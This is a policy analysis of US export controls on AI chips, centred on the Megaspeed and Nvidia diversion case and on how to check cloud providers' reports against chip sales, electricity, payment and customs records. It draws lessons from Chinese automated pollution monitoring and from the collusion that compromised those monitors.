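Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and officials will refuse licence applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.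 Officials can blacklist a company on much weaker evidence than prosecutors need to convict it. Even so, the listing came 17 months after the on-site check.

### Nvidia's statements about diversion

Officials also depended on Nvidia, which had better records of Megaspeed's purchases than they did and was earning money from those purchases. According to Cotton, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed came to nearly 2 percent of its worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year.

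Nvidia repeatedly told the public in 2025 that it had no evidence of diversion. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the company in which Senator Elizabeth Warren collected several of these statements.

| Date | What Nvidia said publicly | What officials had done or have since disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no evidence of diversion to China | Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and asked Nvidia for sales records that month |
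| October 2025 | There was no evidence that its chips had been smuggled into China | Agents had inspected Megaspeed in June, and the Justice Department took over the case after that |
| 20 November 2025 | Huang said that nobody was diverting chips overseas | On the same day the Justice Department announced arrests over chip exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand |

Prosecutors have since alleged that more than $510 million worth of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia chips reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, just as Huang was making the first of these statements. They charged three people in March 2026. One has pleaded guilty, and Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers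 that contain Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed may have been literally true. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that the company's 2023 review "did not find any red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue, and that he still doesn't know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). He compared the chips to Toyota trucks that ended up with the militant group ISIS, since the maker cannot say where either went. But a company that doesn't look for diverted chips won't have evidence of them either. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, a newer and faster generation than the H100, as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim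 Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

The export rules may encourage this. Warren's letter cites official guidance that a seller who notices a red flag, cannot explain it and sells anyway risks being treated as having known about the violation. Deliberate ignorance also counts against the seller, if it can be proved. A customer with no revenue and billions of dollars to spend seems to call for an explanation, but a reviewer who records no red flag doesn't have to look for one.

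Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, but accounts of the date differ. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for the records. Teter said he ordered the block in October, after Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites for compliance checks. Neither date reflects well on Nvidia. If June is right, then in October Nvidia was reassuring the New York Times about a company it had refused to supply for four months. If October is right, Megaspeed remained an approved customer for four months after American agents had inspected it. Nvidia may have supplied few chips in that time, because Cotton's letter says Megaspeed stopped ordering once Singapore and Malaysia began to crack down that summer.

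Teter acknowledged that Nvidia didn't tell the American government about the block, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia may not have told the server makers that resell its chips in the region either. A supplier that refuses a customer has looked at that customer and decided not to trust it, which is close to what a suspicious activity report contains. A bank would have had to report that suspicion. Teter also spoke to Megaspeed's chief executive and its lawyer about Singapore's investigation, and then asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about the bureau's own investigation, which a bank's compliance officer would find alarming. The officials reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share such information.

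### A census paid for by the company

Megaspeed told reporters in 2025 that it complied with the laws of all relevant countries, including American export controls (Thairath Online). On 12 November 2026 its chairman, Tan Yong Pong, announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Tan added that Megaspeed had cooperated with the Bureau's inspections. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company eleven days later.

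A census could help because part of the allegation is about where the hardware went. The law firm could read the serial numbers in Megaspeed's racks and compare them with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers. If nearly every chip was there, that would be real evidence in Megaspeed's favour.

The result of an inspection depends on who supplies the list of chips. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 chips, or 5 percent, are missing. If an inspector asks to see 60 chips picked at random from Nvidia's sales records, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent. If she works from Megaspeed's own list of chips on site, she could inspect thousands without learning that any are missing. Chips can also be moved between sites during a count, much as Mexico City's technicians used one clean car for several customers, so inspectors would have to visit every site at the same time.

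Even an honest count of chips shows only where they were that day. In December 2025 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed an anonymously sourced report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used chips from data centres in other countries. According to that report, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after server companies had inspected the data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes the accusation as one of "ghost" data centres built to pass audits. If this happened, a count on inspection day would have found every chip in place, and only repeated unannounced visits would have caught the removal.

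A census also can't show who used the chips. A company in Shenzhen can use a chip in a Malaysian rack remotely, and the serial number will still match. To identify the users, the law firm would need to examine contracts and payments and establish who owns each tenant.

Because the law firm works for Megaspeed, Megaspeed would normally decide how much of the findings to release, as Microsoft did with its law firm's report. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which the Bureau picks the firm, receives its report directly and sends its own agents to recheck a random sample of chips. Megaspeed could still pay the firm, as the factories in Gujarat now do, so long as it didn't negotiate the fee.

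### Lawful renting before the rule

Serving Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, because American export law did not cover rentals. The New York Times noted that it could be unlawful for a company to do such business on behalf of a Chinese one. The difference between serving a Chinese company and acting on its behalf is clear for a provider with fifty tenants, but much less clear for one that buys chips with a single Chinese tenant's advance payments and then gives that tenant the whole building.

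Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (June 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Malaysia said it was checking the reports. If they are accurate, the operators may have learned more about their customers from the visitors' passports than from the contracts.

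Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade. Nvidia had said that it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, which implies that some did. Warren's letter cites an estimate by the short-seller Culper Research that China drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, and its figure combines smuggling with lawful renting through Southeast Asia. Huang said in April 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero". Both claims could be roughly right, because a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre counts as a Malaysian sale even if all the data centre's customers are Chinese.

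While the renting was lawful, providers had little reason to hide it from American officials. They may therefore have been more candid in contracts, loan applications and investor presentations from before November 2026 than in anything they file now. An official could compare these documents with a provider's later reports. If a Chinese tenant with 2,000 chips disappeared from the provider's records in November and a new Singaporean tenant with 2,000 chips appeared in December, the official would have reason to ask whether they were the same customer.

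### Sellers who refuse any Chinese tenant

Chip sellers reacted long before the rule's 90-day deadline for existing data centres. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that by 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, some sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. Thousands of B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, had gone up for sale. Many had been meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, so those deals had presumably stalled or collapsed. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers, and rents for B300s had fallen by about 7 percent in a month.

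The threat of losing supply had some effect even before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half after visiting data centres, checking contracts and interviewing the people who used the chips. Nvidia could evidently learn a lot about its customers when it had a strong enough reason.

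The evidence that threatening a provider's supply works better than making it report is thin, though the threat certainly worked faster. CNBC relied on two unnamed people. The sellers made their demands within days of the Megaspeed blacklisting and during a congressional inquiry, either of which might have frightened them. Much of the month in which rents fell was also before the rule. And the sellers were responding to the rule's own licensing duty, which applies to them too.

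Speed also does not show that the threat uncovers hidden customers, because Chinese firms that rented openly were the easiest to exclude. A neocloud that rents to a Chinese firm through a Singaporean company can tell the seller that it has no Chinese customers, and the seller has few ways to check.

The threat also changes the calculation in the first section's example, where 30 million dollars of margin against a 200 million dollar fine gave a break-even chance of discovery of 15 percent. If discovery also meant losing future chips on which the neocloud would have earned 100 million dollars, the break-even chance would fall to 10 percent. But the neocloud no longer has any reason to apply for a licence, because the sellers will cut it off for having a Chinese tenant even if the Bureau approves. It will either drop the customer or hide it, without applying to the Bureau. If sellers accepted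 licensed tenants and the Bureau granted half of all applications, the break-even chance would be 5 percent, so the sellers' stricter policy makes concealment profitable at up to twice the chance of discovery.

Sellers that object to any Chinese tenant also shut out customers whom the rule allows. Chinese companies may still rent below the threshold, run commercial recommender systems without a licence, or rent with a licence. The sellers are behaving like the opioid distributors who held up orders for addiction medicine, because an unlawful sale could ruin them, while refusing a lawful one loses them only that sale. There are no figures on how many lawful tenants have lost access, and some may have moved to providers that already own their chips.

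Washington has tied chip supply to reporting more directly for US companies. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), they are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five high-risk countries, which include Singapore and Malaysia, as long as they file monthly reports. A provider therefore loses its easy access to chips if it stops reporting, but not if it reports a Chinese customer. It is easy to notice a missing report but not a misleading one, as the IRS learned with UBS.

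## Checking a provider's report against chips, electricity and trade records

A misleading report can pass for an honest one until someone compares it with records that the provider did not write. Many such records exist for a data centre, including chip makers' sales records, the power company's meter readings and banks' records of rent payments.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can expose | What it misses |
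|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Nvidia, server makers, resellers | Chips the provider did not declare | Private resales, and who uses the chips |
| Electricity use | The power company | More machines running than the provider reported | The kind of work, and sites with their own generators |
| Satellite images | Satellite firms, governments | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and everything indoors |
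| Customers' declarations | Customers, their lenders, regulators | A customer the provider left out | Customers who also keep quiet |
| Payments | Banks, tax offices | Rent or loans from an undeclared customer | Money sent through front companies |
| Other providers' reports | Rival cloud providers | Customers who split their work | Providers that don't report |
| On-site inspection | Officials, auditors | Missing or fake machines | Remote users, and changes after the visit |

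### What each record can show

Sales records cover most chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chip and server makers to hand over several years of sales records. The rationale is that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips from a seller that kept records.

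Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. In December 2026, TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reported that Gigabyte, the manufacturer, had originally shipped the server to Malaysia. The company's records provided a starting point for inquiries, but only after someone had found the server.

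A seller can also compare its records with the machines on site. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Because Nvidia was auditing its own customer, someone else should check for the roughly 50,000 chips that its audit did not find.

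Checking whether the destination has enough power for an order can expose an implausible one before the chips leave the factory. A Bangkok company in the Supermicro smuggling case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts of capacity.

Satellites are useful only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The November rule's threshold is about 760 H100s, which draw less than 1 megawatt. A site of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket.

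Sales records, electricity readings and satellite images don't show who is using the chips, so all three would be consistent with a report that declares every chip but names a Singaporean front company as the user. Payment records and customers' own documents are better for exposing a disguised customer. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which a bank or company registry might have noticed. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, as renting banned Nvidia servers that belong to a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

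### A site with 10,000 chips

The November rule doesn't require providers to file totals for all their customers, so officials would first have to demand them. Suppose they demand totals for a site that bought 10,000 H100-class chips. The provider reports that customers are using 6,000, but the site's power draw is consistent with 9,000 in use.

The 3,000 unexplained chips each have a total processing performance of about 15,800 units, or 47.4 million in total. The rule's threshold is 12 million, so the site would need a licence if Chinese companies were using just over a quarter of the chips.

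Estimating from a meter that 9,000 chips are busy requires assumptions about how much power each chip draws. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio implies about 1 kilowatt for each busy chip, including its share of the server and the cooling. Suppose that an idle chip draws 0.3 kilowatts. If the provider's account is right, the 6,000 busy chips should draw 6 megawatts and the 4,000 idle ones 1.2, for a total of 7.2. The meter shows 9.3. Each chip that goes from idle to busy adds 0.7 kilowatts, so the extra 2.1 megawatts would mean that 3,000 of the chips reported as idle are busy.

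A 10 percent error in the power estimate would be 0.93 megawatts, or about 1,300 chips. An error of that size would still leave at least 1,700 of the 3,000 missing chips unexplained. But it would be large enough to hide a customer with 800 chips, which is enough to cross the threshold. Power readings are therefore much better at finding a large omission than at confirming that a big provider has reported every customer.

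The gap also has several innocent explanations.

- The provider may be using the chips itself, for instance to train its own model. Its job logs and engineers' accounts should show this, and there should be no rent. At 2 dollars an hour, 3,000 chips would earn about 53 million dollars a year, which should appear in the provider's bank records if someone is renting them.
- The customers may be ones the provider thought it didn't have to report, such as local universities. It can produce the contracts, and officials can then check who owns each customer and ask it to confirm how many chips it rented.
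- Technicians may be testing new machines at full load. In that case the power draw should fall after a few days or weeks, and the delivery dates should match.
- Ordinary servers or heavy cooling may account for the extra electricity. Separate meters for each hall would settle this, as would readings from a cooler month.
- The two figures may cover different periods. A provider might report average use over a month while officials look at the busiest afternoon, so both sides should use the same hours.

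Of the explanations a provider can give, its own use is the easiest to abuse, because a hidden customer's work can run under a staff account. Checking payments is the best test, although a customer could disguise its rent as a loan or an investment. If the customer is also a shareholder in the provider, it may already have a plausible reason to send the provider money.

The example also contains a smaller gap, because the site bought 10,000 chips but its power draw accounts for only 9,000. The other 1,000 may be idle spares, or the owner may have sold them to someone in China. Together they amount to 15.8 million units, which is also above the threshold. Only an inspector checking serial numbers can tell whether the chips are switched off or gone, since the meter reading is the same in both cases.

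### Gaps in trade statistics

If chips have left the country, customs records may show it. Mirror statistics are two countries' or firms' records of the same trade, compared to find gaps. In the best-known study, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was about 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of Chinese tax on a product. It was smaller where similar products also had high taxes, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods as similar ones with lower taxes.

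Fisman and Wei could find evidence of evasion without assuming that it explained the whole gap. Shipping delays and clerical habits also create gaps, but there is little reason for those to grow with the tax rate. A gap that grows with the incentive to cheat is therefore better evidence of evasion than a gap that is merely large.

Exporters of AI chips have a motive to mislabel them. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported that the sender had falsely declared the servers as electric components, so Malaysia's statistics for server exports would have missed them. Chinese importers have less reason to mislabel chips under American export controls, because selling them within China is legal, although China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips.

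*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, found that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of that gap may arise simply because China records the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it sends them. If a Taiwanese factory ships a 400,000 dollar server to Malaysia and the buyer sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. This adds 400,000 dollars to the gap whether or not the sale was legal.

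The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. The Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged 350,000 to 450,000 dollars per unit, and this average jumped in 2026. If an AI server costs 450,000 dollars and an ordinary one 10,000, an average of 400,000 means that nearly nine in ten were AI servers. The average price is much stronger evidence than the 75-fold ratio because the difference in recording rules doesn't affect it.

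The analysts put the value at at least about 11 billion dollars in 2026. Some of this may be lawful, since the United States has allowed licensed sales of H200 chips to China since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those chips have arrived. At 400,000 dollars per eight-chip server, they would be worth 2 billion dollars. Even if the analysts counted these chips in their total, most of the 11 billion would remain unexplained.

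A second comparison avoids the detour through Taiwan. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Recording rules could still explain part of the difference, because a Malaysian-made server shipped through Singapore would count as trade between Malaysia and China only in China's figures.

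Officials can use trade statistics to check a country's providers as a group, but not individually. If Malaysia imported 100,000 advanced chips and its data centres could account for only 70,000, officials would know that Malaysian sites deserved inspection. But a chip that a Chinese company rents remotely never crosses the border into China, so mirror statistics do not record the customers the November rule is mainly about.

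### Other estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000. The paper scales this total up for undetected cases and down for allegations that may be wrong, then makes a separate estimate from the number of Chinese sellers and how much each sells. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000.

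The weak point of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. The researchers assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on tax evasion. They compared their result with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Sellers in China and their sales | 2024 | 140,000 chips (range 20,000 to 800,000) |
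| ChinaTalk | Extension of the CNAS figure | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Allegations and sellers | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | Malaysian and Chinese customs records | 2024–2025 | Gap of 3.2 billion dollars |
| Nanos and colleagues | Customs records and prices | 2026 | At least about 11 billion dollars |

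The first three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI followed CNAS's method for counting sellers. Nanos and colleagues say, from their own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1 kilowatt a chip, that would be about 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range. However, the Nanos figure may include another year of smuggling and newer chips that use more power.

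Tracing individual shipments catches very little. C4ADS searched for documents that named restricted chips and identified 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. Their value is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. An official who relied on product descriptions would miss almost everything a careful smuggler sent.

### Customers who split their work or use resellers

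A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers has almost three times the threshold in total, but it could go unnoticed even if every provider reported honestly. The company may not be breaking the rule. It is unclear whether its own software could make the three sites "linked", and the providers might not know if it did.

Splitting one training run between providers used to be impractical because the machines had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might still notice the traffic between sites, but it would struggle to recognise a split run without information from the other providers.

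Software can often recognise AI training from power and network measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, with worse results when a customer splits the work. If three providers each had a 95 percent chance of recognising their part of the work, and their errors were independent, all three would do so 86 percent of the time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that this kind of detection fails badly if customers can disguise training as other work. These tests also don't reveal who owns a customer, so they would help more with the recommender exemption than with finding Chinese parent companies.

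Pooled reporting would have to start well below the rule's threshold. If providers reported only customers with 760 chips or more, the company with three sets of 700 would never appear. With a floor of 100 chips, it would have to split its chips among at least 22 providers to stay hidden. Each report would also need a common identifier for the customer's ultimate owner, because three subsidiaries with different names would otherwise look like three customers. Like the drug distributors' clearinghouse, the pool would work only if nearly every supplier joined, including those outside the United States.

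Resellers need a different check because the firm that runs the machines may see only the reseller's name. Renting through a reseller doesn't remove the licence requirement, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule covers "direct or indirect" access. Officials could apply mirror statistics by comparing the provider's report with the reseller's. If a provider reports renting 3,000 H100s to a reseller, and the reseller reports customers using 2,200, the missing 800 amount to 12.6 million units, just above the threshold. A reseller that reports all 3,000 under false names would still pass this check.

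### Inspectors

An inspector can ask who is renting the machines, follow up on a strange answer and look at the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, video inspection as moderately effective and tracing export documents as weak. These ratings are judgements rather than measured error rates.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit a data centre. American prosecutors allege that the men charged in the Supermicro case set up non-working replica servers, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet and to test whether the machines work. They also suggest that sellers ask customers, at short notice, to return randomly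 chosen chips, which a customer couldn't do quickly if the chips were in China.

When the Bureau visits a data centre, it often lacks a good list of the chips that should be there. Its licence applications and export filings show what exporters shipped over the years, not what a data centre holds today. Only data centres in its programme of pre-approved foreign sites must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The administration requested 450 million dollars for the Bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think the Bureau would still be short of resources.

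The number of sites is the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. For those above 1 megawatt, closer to the rule's threshold, they give only a range of about 1,325 to 30,000. Most don't rent out advanced AI chips, but officials would have to find the ones that do.

Comparing records first would help scarce inspectors find more hidden tenants. Suppose that 300 foreign sites have enough chips to matter, and that inspectors recognise a hidden tenant on half their visits. In the first section's example, a provider no longer gains from staying silent once the chance of discovery reaches 15 percent. To reach that level, inspectors would have to visit 90 sites a year at random. If gaps in sales, power and payment records instead flagged 40 sites, including 80 percent of those with a hidden tenant, visiting those 40 would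 give a dishonest provider a 40 percent chance of discovery. Providers would learn to avoid gaps by inventing customers instead of omitting them, so the Bureau should still choose some sites at random, as was done for the back-checks in Gujarat.

Avellar and Grunewald propose using accredited private auditors to make up for the shortage of officials. The United States has no scheme for accrediting them yet. If the data centres chose and paid these auditors, they would probably be as lenient as the factories' auditors in Gujarat.

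### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Providers object that identifying customers and sharing records could break privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's argument that know-your-customer rules for the cloud conflict with other regulation, including privacy rules. This is a serious objection to reading customers' files or collecting passports from everyone who rents a single chip, but a much weaker one to reporting the owner and chip count of a company that rents hundreds. A government can also write an exception for such reports into its own privacy law, as the United States did for banks, but not into another country's.

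Trade secrets are harder to protect. A sudden rise in a customer's chip count may reveal that it is training a new model, and if cloud providers pooled the reports themselves, each would see how much its rivals were selling. An independent body could instead receive the reports and tell a provider only that a customer's total had crossed the threshold. Foreign customers may still dislike having their usage in an American database. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

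A yearly audit would cost a small provider more relative to what it spends on equipment. At 40,000 dollars a chip, including its share of the server, the 10,000-chip site in the example cost 400 million dollars to equip. An audit at an assumed 100,000 dollars would add 0.025 percent to that, compared with 0.3 percent for a neocloud that spent 32 million dollars on 800 chips. Small providers have a better case for help paying for audits, but they also tend to have the least reputation to lose and are the hardest to see by satellite.

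## Automatic pollution monitors that replaced self-reports

Officials could spend less time comparing records if machines sent them measurements directly. China has done this on a large scale for air pollution, which city governments and power plants used to report themselves. Satellites recorded some of the same pollution, so researchers could check the machines' readings.

### Chinese cities before and after automation

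The Chinese central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, so a high pollution reading could keep a leader from being promoted. For years the cities took those readings themselves and counted their own "blue-sky days", on which pollution stayed below a set level. In *Effortless Perfection* (2013), Ghanem and Zhang looked for odd patterns around that level in daily figures from 2001 to 2010. They found that about half the cities had reported dubious figures for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The dubious figures tended to fall on days when an anomaly was hardest to notice.

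Around 2014 the government switched cities to automatic stations. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to measure how much pollution the cities had been hiding. They searched news reports for the exact day each of 123 cities automated its stations (654 stations in total), then used a regression discontinuity design to compare readings just before and just after that day. Weather, traffic and factory output also affect pollution, but there is no reason to expect them to jump on the day a station changes its equipment, and that day differed from city to city.

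Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent as soon as monitoring was automated, and it stayed higher. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), puts the average jump at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 30 percent of the average level after automation. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the jump to earlier underreporting, which on either figure means the cities had been leaving out between a quarter and a third of their pollution.

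Underreporting is the more likely explanation for most of the jump in readings, because Ghanem and Zhang had found signs of manipulation in the cities' figures years before the equipment changed. The new machines might instead have read higher than the old methods, but that should have raised the readings in nearly every city, and the estimated change was zero or negative in somewhat under 30 percent of them. That evidence is not conclusive, since the estimates for single cities are noisy (only 33 of the increases were statistically significant).

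Online searches for face masks and air filters rose in response to the more accurate figures from automatic monitors, so residents had probably been protecting themselves too little before.

### Contractors who wanted other work from the city

City environmental bureaus still ran the automatic stations, and some officials interfered with the air around the sensors to lower the readings. In response, the central government handed the stations to six private firms in 2016. It chose the firms by tender, gave each one two groups of cities scattered across the country, and paid the operating costs itself. As in the Gujarat experiment, the inspected party no longer chose or paid the inspector.

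The cities found another way to pay the firms that ran their monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus awarded to the six firms for other work, mostly running extra monitoring stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. After the reform, the chance that a city signed such a contract with its own station operator in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of about 12.5 percent. After a city signed one, the pollution its stations reported fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, while satellite-based estimates for the area around the stations did not change.

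Satellite-based estimates follow ground readings only loosely, so the fact that they didn't show a drop of a few percent is weak evidence of collusion by itself. Two other findings strengthen the case.

- The extra contracts came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion. Cities with older secretaries showed no such increase.
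- After signing, local regulators penalised fewer factories for air pollution within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for other kinds of pollution did not change in this way.

The manipulation was small compared with the 35 percent that automation had added to reported pollution, so the central government still had much more accurate figures than before. But Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in the more polluted cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the improvement in air quality that the monitoring programme brought elsewhere.

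Accredited auditors of data centres could face the same temptation. Even if a government assigned and paid them, a provider could also hire them for security testing or tax advice. An accreditation scheme would have to bar auditors from selling other services to the providers they inspect, though Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding.

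### Monitors in power plant chimneys

From 2007, China's environment ministry required heavily polluting plants to install automatic monitors in their chimneys. The plants kept the monitors, but by the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites.

A tougher limit on sulphur dioxide took effect for China's existing coal plants on 1 July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared chimney readings from before and after that date with data from a NASA satellite. Because the satellite cannot separate a plant's smoke from its neighbours', the study concentrated on 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

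| Region | Limit, in milligrams per cubic metre | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 400, cut to 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Heavily polluted and populous | 400, cut to 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small. A fall of 50.9 log points equals a fall of about 40 percent.

Where the limit was milder, the satellite readings fell about two-thirds as much as the chimney readings. Among plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, both fell by almost the same amount, about 27 log points. This strongly supports the monitors, because the plants could not tamper with the satellite data.

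Where the limit was strictest, the chimney readings fell furthest, but the satellite readings did not fall. If the satellite readings had again fallen two-thirds as much as the chimney readings, they would have dropped by about 33 points. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the data rule out a fall of that size but not a small one. The comparison also uses only 190 monthly observations, about as many as six plants would produce over the whole period.

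Karplus and colleagues think it plausible that some plants in the strict regions manipulated their readings. They found no sign that neighbouring factories had polluted more and so masked a real improvement. They also looked at gaps in the data, which lasted 19 days on average and which plants attributed to malfunctioning pollution controls. Readings after a gap resembled those before it in the milder regions, but in the strict regions plants reported much better compliance after a few weeks without data.

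Another explanation is that some boilers had no monitor, so a plant could burn more coal in those and less in the monitored ones. Every reading would be accurate, but together they would understate the plant's pollution. A cloud provider that measured only some of its chips could do the same by moving an unlicensed customer to the unmeasured ones.

Many plants in the strict regions reported their own violations. The share of hours in which they met the limit fell from 100 percent to around 50 percent after the deadline, and nearly half of the plants had still not complied in June 2016. The researchers conclude that manipulation was far from universal and may have grown as compliance became harder or more expensive.

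The fines were also badly designed, because the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. Suppose a plant pays 100,000 yuan for exceeding the limit and another 50,000 if officials discover that it hid this, and that they discover one case in five. Reporting honestly costs the plant 100,000 yuan, and falsifying the data costs it 30,000 on average. The extra fine would have to exceed 400,000 yuan before honesty became cheaper. A monitor that reports every violation makes the first fine nearly certain, so it also increases the reward for tampering.

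China has since introduced penalties for falsifying data and interfering with monitoring. The regulations took effect in January 2026, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*, but firms must still monitor themselves. In a July plan, the government promised tighter oversight of that self-monitoring (summarized in Enviliance's *China Unveils 15th Five-Year Plan for Ecological Environmental Monitoring* (2026)). Whether the new penalties are large enough depends on how often officials discover false data, which neither document shows.

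### Volkswagen's laboratory results

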